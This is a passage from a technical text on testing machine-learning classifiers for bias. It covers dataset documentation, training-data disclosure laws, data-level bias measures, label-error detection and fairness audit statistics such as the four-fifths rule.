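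Documentation can also become separated from the data. *In the Picture* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues, 2025) reports that CheXpert, the chest X-ray dataset used in several experiments on sex bias, was released without a datasheet. Some of its creators later helped write one, but the dataset's page doesn't link to it. Users also can't learn from that page about shortcuts that other researchers found after publication unless someone updates it. The team built a trial database that connects 16 medical datasets with 24 later findings, extra annotations and derived datasets. It depends on researchers to contribute entries, and nobody yet checks the entries for accuracy.

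### Testing the documentation

The simplest test is to count the missing answers. Kunilovskaya and colleagues score each labelling task as

score = (applicable details reported) / (applicable details).

The denominator leaves out questions that don't apply, such as how annotators resolved disagreements when there was only one annotator. A dataset can score 1 on this measure and still have a bad guideline or false statements about its contents, so testers also need to compare the documentation with the data.

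**Can a second team reproduce the labels?** The tester gives new annotators only the written guideline and has them label a sample from each group. This tests whether the guideline is enough to determine the labels, even if those labels are wrong. Teams often settle hard cases in meetings and never write down the rule. In the 2021 study, Geiger and colleagues gave trained students detailed instructions, but an individual's first answer matched the final one only 73% of the time. The final answers came from group discussions, so someone with only the instructions would probably have reached different answers on many items.

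Clearer instructions may help labellers agree. In the 2019 study, all the labellers gave the same answer 67% of the time in the first round, and 85% after the team had revised the instructions and rechecked every paper. Part of that increase may have come from how the papers were rechecked, because five people labelled each paper in the first round but as few as two rechecked it, and they had seen a summary of the earlier answers.

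It helps to have the original annotators relabel the same sample as the new team. Suppose they reproduce 90% of their own labels in every group, while the new team reproduces 88% of those labels for comments in standard English and 65% for comments in a dialect. The original annotators may share an unwritten rule about the dialect, or they may understand it better than the new team. The tester can ask both teams to explain the labels on which they differ. Annotators may also interpret the words in a guideline differently. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues note that "opacity", a common label for chest X-rays, means different things to doctors in different countries.

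**Can each label be traced to its source?** The tester draws a random sample of labels and looks for the original record, the person or program that assigned each label, the version of the guideline they used, and any votes that the team later merged. If the tester can trace all 300 labels in a sample, the share of untraceable labels in the dataset is probably below 1% (the 95% upper limit is about 3/300). The tester should count failures by group, since they may all come from one hospital or office. Tracing can also reveal errors, such as those software made when extracting the NIH X-ray labels from radiologists' reports.

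The tester should check whether the stated group shares match the data, counting people and examples separately. Suppose a datasheet correctly lists 1,000 patients, 40% of them women, but each man has three images and each woman has one. Women then account for only 400 of the 2,200 images, or 18%, and the learning algorithm averages its errors over images. The tester should also count each group's examples within each class, because a dataset with many women may include very few who are ill.

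### Tracing a prediction to training examples

Data attribution estimates how much particular training examples contributed to a prediction. The direct method is to remove an example, retrain the model and see what changes, but testing every example in a dataset of a million would require a million retrainings. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied them to modern machine learning in 2017.

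Let z be a training example, t a test case, n the number of training examples, and L the loss, which measures how wrong the model is. If the developer removed z, then

change in loss on t ≈ (1/n) × ∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

The gradient ∇L(z) lists how the loss on z changes as each of the model's adjustable numbers increases. The Hessian, H, is a matrix describing how sharply the average training loss curves around the trained model. Multiplying the gradient by H⁻¹ and dividing by n gives the shift in these adjustable numbers when z is removed from the training data. Multiplying that shift by ∇L(t) converts it into a change in the loss on the test case. A negative result means z was making the prediction for t worse.

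Suppose a model has a single parameter θ, which is the score it gives every applicant, and its loss is ½(label − θ)². If 60 of 100 training labels are 1 and 40 are 0, the best θ is 0.60. For an example labelled 0, the gradient is 0.60 and the second derivative H is 1, so removing that example should raise θ by about 0.60/100 = 0.006. Retraining without it gives 60/99, or about 0.606, which matches. For a suitable test applicant (label 1), the gradient is −0.40, so the loss changes by about 0.006 × (−0.40) = −0.0024, which means the removed example was slightly worsening the model's prediction for that applicant.

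Koh and Liang showed how influence scores can expose a badly chosen sample. They trained a logistic regression to predict which diabetic patients would return to hospital. The training data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had returned. They removed 20 of the 21 children who had not returned, leaving four children, three of whom had. The model then wrongly predicted that many children in the test set would return. For one of these errors, the four children left in the training data were the most influential examples, each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next.

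To look for biased labels, a tester can replace the loss on t with the gap between two groups' average scores. The formula then estimates how much each training example widens or narrows the gap, and the tester can send the examples that widen it most to relabellers. Measuring the gap also doesn't require test labels, which may be biased themselves. If they were biased against women, a correctly labelled training example of a woman could appear harmful under the loss because it moves the model's predictions away from the test labels.

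A correctly labelled example can also be influential if the person it describes is unusual. The method can also miss widespread bias. If annotators wrongly marked a thousand similar comments as toxic, removing one would change very little, because the model would learn the same thing from the other 999.

Influence estimates are often wrong for deep networks. The formula assumes that training reached a single best solution and that removing an example moves it only slightly. A deep network has many possible solutions, and developers usually stop training before reaching any of them exactly. Researchers must also approximate the Hessian, which has a trillion entries for a network with a million adjustable numbers. Samyadeep Basu and colleagues found in 2020 that influence estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deeper ones. In 2022, Juhan Bae and colleagues found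 that the estimates came closer to measuring a different effect, how the trained model would change if it stopped fitting an example but kept its other predictions much the same.

Newer methods avoid some of these problems. TracIn (2020) uses copies of the model saved during training and adds up how much learning from z would have reduced the loss on t at each stage, so it doesn't need the Hessian. TRAK (2023) approximates the network with a simpler model and averages the results over several trained networks. MAGIC (2025) calculates how small changes to the data affect the whole training process. It predicts the effect of removing examples far more accurately than the earlier methods, but it requires repeating the training run, which outside testers usually can't do.

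Testers can check whichever method they use by removing the hundred examples it ranks as contributing most to the gap, retraining, and measuring the gap again. They should compare the result with that of removing a hundred random examples, and repeat both several times, because retraining alone can change the gap.

### Laws on disclosing training data

Many developers build classifiers on large language models or use those models as annotators, so they may need to know what data the models were trained on. Since August 2025, European Union law has required providers of new general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks, to publish a summary of their training content. Providers of models that were already on the market have until August 2027. One stated aim of the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) is to help companies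 that build on a model assess the diversity of its data and prevent discrimination.

Providers must name large public datasets, describe their other sources, and list the internet domains that supplied the most scraped content, normally the top 10%. They report the amount of each type of data by choosing one of three broad ranges, and don't have to reveal the exact mix of sources. The summary must cover later stages of training, where human labels are common, but the notice doesn't list annotators or labelling guidelines among the required details. A developer could learn that a model's data came mostly from certain websites without learning who decided which answers were good.

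Blankvoort and colleagues had found only five of these summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major provider. The EU's AI Office could not yet enforce the duty. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand corrections, and providers face fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California's *Civil Code section 3111* (AB 2013) has required developers of generative AI systems to post a summary of their training data since January 2026. It applies to systems released since 2022 that are available to Californians. The law lists 12 topics for the summary, including the sources of the datasets, the number of data points, when the developer collected them and whether they contain personal information. For labelled datasets, developers must describe the types of labels, but the list doesn't include who assigned them. Popular AI (2026) reports in *Can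 California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* that OpenAI's summary groups the data for all its systems into broad sources, such as public material and information from users and human trainers.

Elon Musk's company xAI has sued to stop California from enforcing the law against it. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend enforcement. An appeals court heard the case on 18 November but had not published a decision by 28 November, so the duty remained in force.

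A bank's loan classifier usually falls outside both duties because it is neither a general-purpose model nor a generative system. Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, which sets data requirements for high-risk systems, is more relevant.

### The case against disclosure

Companies' main objection to disclosing training data is that their choice of data is a trade secret. According to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026), xAI told the court that California's disclosure law would "eviscerate" trade secret protections. The company also argues that even a partial list of sources could show rivals what to collect, and that the law violates its freedom of speech. California replies that the law requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. In MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure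 law before US appellate court* (2026), the state's attorney general says the information will help consumers choose between models. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a brief supporting the state, argues that the public needs such laws because large companies control what outsiders can learn about their systems.

A tester looking for label bias mostly needs the labelling guideline, a description of the annotators, and agreement rates by group, rather than the data sources that the companies reasonably want to keep secret. This information would tell a rival much less about where to find data, though a rival could still copy a guideline that was expensive to develop. A company can show it to an auditor in confidence, but the public then has to trust the auditor.

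Privacy is a stronger objection to releasing individual records. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues warn that people can sometimes be identified from anonymised medical data, although testers need details such as age and sex to check for bias. Publishing the ages, ethnicities and political views of annotators could also identify them if a project had only three. Totals for each group are safer, but they can still expose people in very small groups, which are often the ones a tester most wants to examine. The organisation can instead run the tests internally and publish the results.

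Partnership on AI's *ABOUT ML Reference Document*, a guide from a non-profit coalition, warns that disclosing how developers evaluate a system may help people manipulate it, but can help activists expose harm. It also notes that inaccurate documentation may create legal liability, while clearly stating a model's limits may protect its developer if someone else misuses it.

Finally, documentation takes time, and small firms have less of it to spare. The EU template lets them list fewer internet domains for this reason. How much time it takes depends largely on when the work is done. Kunilovskaya and colleagues estimate that extracting and agreeing on the details of 72 labelling tasks from published papers took about €6,300 of staff time, and many of the details were missing. An annotation manager can record the same facts in a few minutes during the project.

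## What can be tested in the data before a model is trained?

Even when good documentation shows where a dataset came from, a tester still has to check its examples and labels. Several tests do this without the finished classifier, although most train small auxiliary models, such as one that predicts a person's sex from the other features. At this stage, developers can still collect other examples or choose another target. They can also test a dataset once and use the results for every model they later train on it for the same task.

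### Group sizes, separation and proxies

Besides experimenting with missing people and flipped labels, Ceccon and colleagues proposed three measures that require only the features, the labels and a protected attribute with two groups. Call the historically advantaged group A and the other group B. The representation difference is

RD = (A's share of the examples) − (B's share of the examples).

In Adult, 68% of the people are men, so RD for gender is 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36. This imbalance is a fault if half the people the classifier will judge are women, but not if only a third are. RD is also a poor guide to harm. Folktables has the highest RD of the team's datasets, 0.78, but one of the smallest gaps in true positive rate. RD is based only on the number of people in each group, so it can't show whether the women in a dataset are unusual, for example because nearly all of them work full-time.

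Separation difference is a test for label bias. The tester trains a simple classifier on part of the data, scores the rest, and checks how well the scores separate positive from negative labels in each group. The measure applies AUC to pairs of groups. Write AUC(A, B) for the probability that a random positive example from group A scores higher than a random negative one from group B. Then

cross-group difference = AUC(A, B) − AUC(B, A),

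within-group difference = AUC(A, A) − AUC(B, B),

and the separation difference is the average of the two. Suppose the test data contain four people from each group, with these scores.

| | Labelled positive | Labelled negative |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.9, 0.7 | 0.4, 0.2 |
| Group B | 0.6, 0.3 | 0.5, 0.1 |

Both positives in group A score above both negatives, so AUC(A, A) is 1. In group B, the positive scores above the negative in three of the four pairs, so AUC(B, B) is 0.75. The cross-group values are also 1 and 0.75, which makes the separation difference 0.25.

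The test relies on biased labels being hard to predict. If managers marked down some suitable women at random, those women look suitable but have a negative label, and no classifier can rank them in line with their labels. The test can therefore miss bias that follows a rule. If managers marked down every woman who worked part-time, and the features include working hours, the classifier can learn to predict the biased labels, and the separation difference may not rise. The separation difference can also be high when all the labels are right, because the features may be less informative about one group.

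The third measure is proxy strength, the AUC of a model that predicts the protected attribute from the other features. The result depends on that model, since a weak one may miss combinations of features that a stronger one would use. Developers cannot always fix a high value. For sex in chest X-rays, the AUC was almost 1, and developers cannot remove the patient's anatomy from the image.

Ceccon and colleagues tested the measures by removing people and flipping labels, as before, and by adding an artificial proxy feature made from the protected attribute plus random noise. On nearly all the datasets, each measure rose with the kind of damage it was meant to detect and stayed fairly flat under the other kinds.

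The exception was Compas, where flipping up to 95% of Black defendants' favourable labels barely changed the separation difference. Changes in its two halves, the within-group and cross-group differences, may have cancelled out. When the features are weak proxies for race, the flipped cases keep their high scores, so negatives in group B become hard to tell from positives in either group. This raises the within-group difference but lowers the cross-group one. Cancellation can't be the whole explanation, because Folktables has equally weak proxies and the measure did rise there, but it is still a good reason to examine the two halves separately.

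The team calls the set of three measures a Data Bias Profile and suggests including it in a dataset's documentation. It could also help developers choose a remedy. Proxy strength and separation difference were both high for Adult with marital status as the protected attribute, and both low for Folktables. Removing the feature most closely correlated with the protected attribute made a model trained on Adult much fairer, but made almost no difference on Folktables.

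The team gives no thresholds for acceptable values, so a profile is mainly useful for comparing datasets. The team also describes the Adult dataset as having considerable label bias, although nobody had flipped any labels in that version. The result may only mean that incomes are harder to predict for unmarried people.

### Attributes that could become shortcuts

High proxy strength means that a model could detect a person's group, but knowing the group may not help it predict the label. G-AUDIT, a test described in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025), measures both how easily a model can read an attribute from the input (its "detectability") and how much information the attribute carries about the label (its "utility"). It works for any recorded attribute, including the camera that took a picture. A model could use an attribute that scores high on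 both measures as a shortcut for predicting the label.

Utility is the mutual information between the attribute and the label:

utility = H(label) − H(label | attribute).

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. If there are two classes and a share p of the examples is in one of them, H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). This is 1 when the classes are equally common and 0 when every example has the same label. The second term in the formula for utility is the average uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known.

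ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) describes skin images from two clinics that used different cameras. One clinic mainly treated patients at high risk of cancer. The table uses invented numbers for a similar dataset of 200 images.

| | Malignant | Benign | Share malignant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera 1 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Camera 2 | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Lighter skin | 72 | 108 | 40% |
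| Darker skin | 8 | 12 | 40% |

Overall, 40% of the images are malignant, so H(label) is 0.97 bits. Once the camera is known, the remaining uncertainty about the label is 0.97 bits for camera 1 and 0.72 bits for camera 2, or 0.85 bits on average. The camera's utility is 0.97 − 0.85 = 0.12 bits. Skin colour has zero utility because the share of malignant images is the same in both groups. G-AUDIT also corrects for the number of categories, since an attribute with many values will partly match the labels by chance.

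To measure detectability, the tester divides the dataset into several parts, trains a model on all but one of them to predict the attribute from the input, and applies it to the part left out. The tester repeats this until every example has a prediction, then calculates the mutual information between the predicted and actual attributes. In medical images, a model could predict the attribute from the disease itself. For example, it could predict age by detecting tumours if most patients with tumours are old. The tester therefore trains separate models for malignant and benign cases.

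Drenkow and colleagues audited ISIC 2019, a collection with 25,331 training images of skin lesions, leaving out those with missing attributes.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

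The main risks were the image's original size and year, which most people would not think to check. The team had resized and cropped every image to the same dimensions, so the models could not read the original size directly. But that size probably indicates which camera or clinic produced the image, and both leave other traces in the picture.

Even a utility of 0.05 could matter. With two equally common classes, a yes-or-no attribute that matched the label only 63% of the time would have about that much. To estimate how much harm such an attribute could do, the researchers added an artificial mark that a model could always detect, and varied how closely it matched the label. They then tested the trained models on images in which the mark always indicated the wrong class. At the utilities they had measured for the real attributes, AUC was about 0.2 lower than when the mark kept its usual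 relation to the label. For example, it could fall from 0.9 to 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing. This is a worst case, because real attributes are harder to detect and a new hospital is unlikely to reverse an association completely.

The team also audited 5,201 excerpts from medical records that annotators had labelled for stigmatising language. In two of the three tasks, the clinical specialty had more utility than the patient's race or sex. A model that relied on specialty could still treat groups differently, since all the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were women and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black. In a third dataset, of intensive care patients, many of the most detectable attributes indicated whether a value was missing. Whether staff recorded a patient's temperature, for example, can be a clue to how they were treating the patient.

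G-AUDIT can test only recorded attributes. According to ICT&health, one of the two clinics often put a ruler in its photographs, so a classifier might associate rulers with cancer. The audited records have no entry for rulers, so someone would first have to notice them and mark the images that contain them. G-AUDIT also tests attributes one at a time. If one clinic used flash mainly for malignant lesions and the other mainly for benign ones, flash could have no utility overall, but a model that recognised the clinic could still use it to predict malignancy.

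Even a high score on both measures does not prove a fault. Age affects the risk of skin cancer, so a doctor has to judge whether a classifier should use it. A utility of zero for skin colour also does not show that the dataset is fair to people with darker skin. In the invented example, they make up only 10% of the images, and their labels could be much less accurate.

### More examples or different labels?

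Once developers suspect a problem, they have to decide whether to collect more examples or replace the labels. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) presents AEquity, a method for making this choice from a small sample. AEquity uses an autoencoder, a model that compresses an input and then reconstructs it.

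1. The tester draws equal numbers of people from each group and records every candidate label for each person.
2. For each group and label, the tester trains the autoencoder on increasing numbers of people with that label, and plots its reconstruction error against the number.
3. From the way this learning curve bends, the tester estimates how many examples the model needs. The AEq value is the base-2 logarithm of that number, so a value that is higher by 1 means twice as many examples.
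4. The tester compares the groups' values for each candidate label and chooses the label with the smallest difference.
5. The tester then repeats the calculation with the groups combined. If the combined value is below both groups' own values, the developers should collect balanced data. If it is above either, they should collect more from the group with the higher value.

The team tried this on the health data in which costs had understated Black patients' needs. With only 1,024 patients and total cost as the label, the AEq values of high-risk Black and White patients differed by 0.47, so one group needed about 1.4 times as many examples as the other. With active chronic conditions as the label, the difference was indistinguishable from zero (95% interval −0.04 to 0.16). The method therefore supported the same label that Obermeyer's team had preferred after a much larger analysis.

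This is encouraging, but AEq measures how hard a group is to learn, which isn't directly connected to how ill its members are. Two groups could be equally varied even if one were much sicker. The rule for choosing a label also assumes that people with the same label are about equally varied in every group, which may be false if a disease takes more forms in one group than in another.

The evidence on collecting examples is mixed. For nine findings in chest X-rays, collecting data as AEquity recommended reduced the AUC gap between Black and White patients by 29% to 96.5%. For collapsed lung tissue (atelectasis), the gap fell from 6.4 to 0.6 percentage points, and the classifier improved for Black patients without getting worse for White patients. For consolidation, the gap also shrank, but AUC fell by about 4 points in both groups. The effects were smaller with a larger, more accurate network,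 where the gap for pneumothorax fell from 7.4 to 7.0 points, again with lower AUC for both groups.

Gulamali and colleagues also used AEquity on a US health survey to choose between predicting death within one year and death within five years. They chose five years, prioritised data from Black participants, and cut the racial gap in AUC by up to 80%. But they report AEq values of 7.0 for White participants, 6.6 for Black participants and 7.0 for both together. A developer following the published rule would not prioritise Black participants based on these values. One of the figures may be a misprint, but the example is weak evidence for the rule until someone explains the discrepancy.

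If AEquity flags a distorted label, the developers still need a better one. The team did not test for label bias in the X-rays because it lacked more reliable labels for comparison. AEquity also can't establish the cause of a difference between groups. A group may be harder to learn because its members reach hospital later in their illness, but the tester needs data on access to care to confirm that.

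### Finding individual wrong labels

Confident learning is a method of picking out examples whose labels are probably wrong. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, applied it to ten well-known datasets of images, text and audio. The tester first trains a classifier on parts of the data in turn, so that every example gets a predicted probability for each class from a model that has not trained on it. The method uses these probabilities to estimate how often each true class receives each label, and hence the total number of errors. If it estimates 500 errors, it flags the 500 examples with the lowest margin, where

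margin = (probability of the recorded label) − (highest probability of any other label).

If a comment is labelled "toxic" but the model gives it only a 10% chance of being toxic, its margin is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, which would put it near the top of the list. People then check the flagged examples.

In the study, five crowdworkers reviewed each flagged example, and a label counted as wrong if fewer than three of them agreed with it. For the two largest datasets, they reviewed only a random sample of the flagged examples. On average, at least 3.3% of the test labels were wrong. The share ranged from 0.15% for a set of handwritten digits to about 10% for a set of quick drawings, and was 5.8% for ImageNet. These are minimum estimates because nobody checked the examples the method did not flag.

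Only 51% of the flagged labels were wrong. The proportion ranged from 15 out of 100 for the digits to 275 out of 307 for the audio clips. Many false alarms were unusual examples with correct labels, such as a picture of an aeroplane taken from inside the cockpit. If developers deleted every flagged example without checking, they would lose some of the most unusual members of each class, which may include members of any group that is rare in the data.

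Wrong test labels can also make developers choose the wrong model. On ImageNet's mislabelled examples, larger networks matched the wrong labels more often than smaller ones, and matched the corrected labels less often. Correcting the labels did not change the ranking of models on the whole test set. But if the share of mislabelled examples had been six percentage points higher, a small network would have beaten a larger one on the corrected labels, and developers using the original labels would still have preferred the larger one.

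The method has a serious weakness for detecting label bias because it assumes that the chance of an error depends only on an example's true class, as when annotators mistake tigers for cheetahs more often than for CD players. With label bias, the chance also depends on the group. Suppose 90% of the women with certain features are suitable for a job, the features identify them as women, and managers wrongly labelled a fifth of the suitable ones "unsuitable". The model learns a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 that such a woman is labelled "suitable". A wrongly rejected woman then has a margin of 0.28 − 0.72 = −0.44, so the method may well flag her even though its assumption is false here.

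If the managers marked down 60% of the suitable women, the learned probability of a "suitable" label is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. A wrongly rejected woman now has a margin of 0.64 − 0.36 = +0.28 and looks correctly labelled. Women correctly marked as suitable have a margin of −0.28, so the method would flag them instead. Human reviewers could clear them, but would never see the real errors. Parikh's team had a similar problem with a related technique, which became less effective when all the women's outlines were wrong.

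As with any relabelling, the tester should count the results by group and direction and include a random sample of unflagged examples.

### Do gaps in the labels predict gaps in the model?

The easiest test is to calculate the usual group fairness measures on the labels. If 30% of the men in a training set have the label "suitable" and 20% of the women do, the demographic parity difference in the data is 10 percentage points. In *Data vs. Model Machine Learning Fairness Testing*, Shome, Cruz and van Deursen (2024) tested whether this difference and the corresponding ratio change with the same measures calculated on a model's predictions. They used four kinds of model and eight combinations of dataset and protected attribute, and repeated each of the 32 cases 50 times with different random splits.

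In models trained on 60% of the available training data, the ratio in the labels and the ratio in the predictions tended to rise and fall together. The correlation was positive and statistically significant in 15 of the 32 cases, and reached 0.69 for race in Compas with logistic regression. In models trained on all the training data, the correlation was significant in only seven cases, and it was negative in five of those.

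Shome and colleagues suggest that models with enough data learn to make fairer predictions despite biased labels. Another plausible explanation is that large random samples of one dataset hardly differ, so there is little variation for the models to reflect. The training and test sets also come from the same data, so if more of the high-earning women happen to land in the training set, fewer are left for the test set, which can push the two measures in opposite directions. Either way, the correlations compare samples of one dataset, so they don't show that a dataset with a larger gap produces a less fair model than a different dataset with a smaller gap.

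A model can easily be more biased than its training data when the features are more informative about one group, although the team considers this unlikely. Suppose 40% of the applicants in each of two groups are suitable. In group A, the features identify them perfectly. In group B, the work histories are missing, so the model gives everyone in that group a score of 0.4. With a threshold of 0.5, it accepts 40% of group A and nobody from group B. The predictions therefore have a gap of 40 percentage points even though the labels have none.

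The calculation uses only labels and groups, so its result also stays the same when developers add or remove features, even though the model's fairness may change. Shome and colleagues therefore recommend testing both before and after training when features change. The label gap is more useful as a warning for systems that developers retrain regularly. If it rises from 10 to 18 points between one month's data and the next, someone should find out why before training the next version.

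### A biased label or a real difference?

In the earlier recruitment example, 50 of the 100 applicants in group A and 30 of the 100 in group B are labelled "suitable". Two explanations fit group B's figure equally well.

| | Labels are biased | Difference is real |
|---|---|---|
| Truly suitable in group B | 50 | 30 |
| Suitable people marked down | 20 | 0 |
| Recorded as suitable | 30 | 30 |

In general,

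recorded rate = true rate × (1 − share of suitable people marked down),

as long as nobody marked unsuitable people up. The file contains only the left-hand side. Here 0.30 could be 0.50 × 0.60 or 0.30 × 1. The same rows, with the same features and labels, could have come from either history. A test that uses only those rows must give the same result for both, however sophisticated it is. More rows from the same source would make the 30% more precise without helping to choose between the two accounts. Ceccon and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to distinguish a biased dataset from an accurate record of groups that differ.

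Testers need an added assumption or fact to tell how much of the gap in labels between the groups is label bias. They would attribute the whole gap to label bias if they assumed the groups were equally suitable, and none of it if they assumed the labels were right. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (2022) observes that methods for making classifiers fairer, or for collecting data more fairly, often assume the labels are right without saying so. Either assumption may be reasonable for a particular job, but testers have to justify it with knowledge of the work and the applicants.

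A little outside evidence can be enough to tell biased labels from a real difference between the groups. Suppose the employer gives a reliable work test to 35 people chosen at random from the 70 in group B recorded as unsuitable. If the labels are biased as in the table, about ten of them should pass, and if the difference is real, none should. The employer should also test some of the people recorded as unsuitable in group A, in case the managers were too strict with everyone.

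## How is a fairness audit across user groups carried out?

Tests on the data can't show how a finished classifier treats people. For that, an auditor has to run it on real cases and compare the results for different groups. A fairness audit is a structured comparison of this kind. The auditor may work for the developer, for the organisation that uses the classifier, or for neither, and normally takes these steps:

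1. Define the decision and list the groups to compare.
2. Choose a measure, such as the selection rate, and the size of gap that would count as a problem.
3. Collect cases like those the classifier will judge, with a record of each person's group.
4. Calculate each group's rate, the gaps between groups, and the margins of error.
5. Break the results down, for example by job or location, and by combinations of attributes.
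6. Report the results, including what the audit could not test.

The auditor should complete the first two steps before seeing any results. Someone who picks the measure afterwards can easily and unintentionally choose the one that makes the classifier look best.

### Which decision?

Many decisions have several stages, and a gap between user groups can arise at any of them. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) audited Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency, and divided its work into seven stages. An employer submits a vacancy, and the agency assigns it to an analyst, who turns the requirements into search terms. The analyst enters them into TalentClue, a commercial platform, which returns matching profiles. The analyst then draws up a shortlist, and the employer decides whom to hire.

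An audit of the whole process has to start with everyone who could have been considered. Testing only the platform would not show whether an analyst passes over older candidates, and comparing only shortlisted and hired candidates would not show whether the search left older ones out.

### Calibration and equal error rates

In most cases it is mathematically impossible for a classifier to pass every fairness test. The proofs came out of a dispute about Compas, a tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, which developed the tool, replied that Black and white defendants rated high-risk were about equally likely to reoffend.

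Both claims can be true, as Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed with a formula that holds for any classifier and any group. If p is the group's base rate, then

false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × true positive rate.

In the Compas data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. A classifier with a precision of 0.65 and a true positive rate of 0.60 for both groups would have a false positive rate of 0.34 for Black defendants and 0.21 for white defendants. A developer could equalise the false positive rates only by letting the precision or the true positive rate differ between the groups.

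Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for classifiers that give each person a probability. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: in each group, 70% of the people who score 0.7 are positive, and likewise for every other score.
- Balance for the positive class: positive people have the same average score in each group.
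- Balance for the negative class: negative people have the same average score in each group.

The core of the proof takes only a few lines. Let x be the average score of a group's positive members and y that of its negative members. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to its base rate, so p = p × x + (1 − p) × y. Rearranging gives

y = p / (1 − p) × (1 − x).

The two balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. If the base rates differ, p / (1 − p) differs too, and the equation can hold for both groups only if x = 1 and y = 0, which means the classifier is certain about everyone and always right. So a classifier can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or its predictions are perfect. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a classifier can come close to meeting all three only if it comes close to one of these two cases. The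 result also applies to human decision-makers.

The theorem implies that some gap must exist, but a developer can't use it to excuse every gap. The gap may be larger than necessary, and better information about both groups might reduce errors for both. The base rates also come from recorded labels, so label bias may explain part of the difference between them.

The auditor has to choose a measure based on which mistakes do the most harm. If a positive result leads to punishment, the false positive rate shows how often innocent members of each group are punished. If a judge or doctor reads the score as a probability, calibration is essential, because otherwise the same score would mean different things for different groups. If the labels are unreliable, the auditor can use the selection rate instead.

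Equal false positive rates across groups aren't always an improvement. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) examined how false positive rates change as risk estimates for Black defendants become less accurate, under a fixed policy of detaining everyone with an estimated risk above 25%. The rates became equal only when the estimates for Black defendants were barely better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.57. At that point, Black defendants were detained largely by chance rather than because they were the riskiest. An auditor would notice this by reporting each group's accuracy alongside the gap in false positive rates.

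### The four-fifths rule

The best-known limit on gaps in selection rates is the American four-fifths rule. Under the guidelines in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), federal agencies generally regard a group's selection rate as evidence of "adverse impact" if it is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, which means an impact ratio below 0.8. A smaller gap can still count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant.

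Auditors therefore often combine the ratio with a significance test. Let s₁ and s₂ be the selection rates of the two groups, n₁ and n₂ the numbers of applicants, and s the selection rate of both groups together. Then

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[s(1 − s)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)].

If both groups had the same chance of selection, z would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 only about 5% of the time. The table shows two audits, each with selection rates of 60% and 45%.

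| | Smaller audit | Larger audit |
|---|---|---|
| Group A selected | 120 of 200 | 600 of 1,000 |
| Group B selected | 18 of 40 | 90 of 200 |
| Impact ratio | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 95% interval for the ratio | 0.52 to 1.08 | 0.64 to 0.88 |
| z | 1.75 | 3.92 |

The smaller audit fails the four-fifths rule, but its z is below 1.96, so the gap could be due to chance. This doesn't show that the classifier is fair, because the interval for the ratio runs from 0.52 to 1.08. The data are compatible with group B having about half of group A's chance of selection, and also with group B having no disadvantage. In the larger audit, chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. However, z only shows that the two rates differ, and the true ratio could still be slightly above 0.8.

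An audit's statistical power is its chance of detecting a gap that really exists. If the true rates are 60% for group A and 45% for group B, an audit of 200 people from A and 40 from B has only about a 42% chance of getting a z above 1.96. To raise that chance to 80%, the auditor would need about 510 people from A and 100 from B. This calculation is worth doing before collecting any cases, because an organisation that wants to pass an audit has an incentive to keep the sample small.

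In very large samples, a difference in selection rates can be statistically significant and still pass the four-fifths rule. If a classifier selects 50% of 5,000 people in one group and 45% of 5,000 in another, z is 5.0 but the impact ratio is 0.90, above the 0.80 threshold. At the first group's rate, the classifier would have selected 250 more people from the second group.

The ratio is also a weak test when nearly everyone gets the favourable outcome. Suppose a fraud classifier flags 3% of group A and 6% of group B. The favourable outcome is not being flagged, so the impact ratio is 0.94 / 0.97 = 0.97. But members of group B are twice as likely to face an investigation. For a classifier like this, the auditor should also compare the rates of the unfavourable outcome.

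Raghavan and Kim (2026) point out that courts use such statistical tests to decide whether an existing practice deserves more scrutiny, while developers use them as a target when building a model. A classifier can meet the target and still deserve scrutiny. For example, a developer could reach a ratio of 0.81 by recommending extra people from the less selected group at random, which would satisfy the rule without making the classifier any better at recognising who in that group is suitable.

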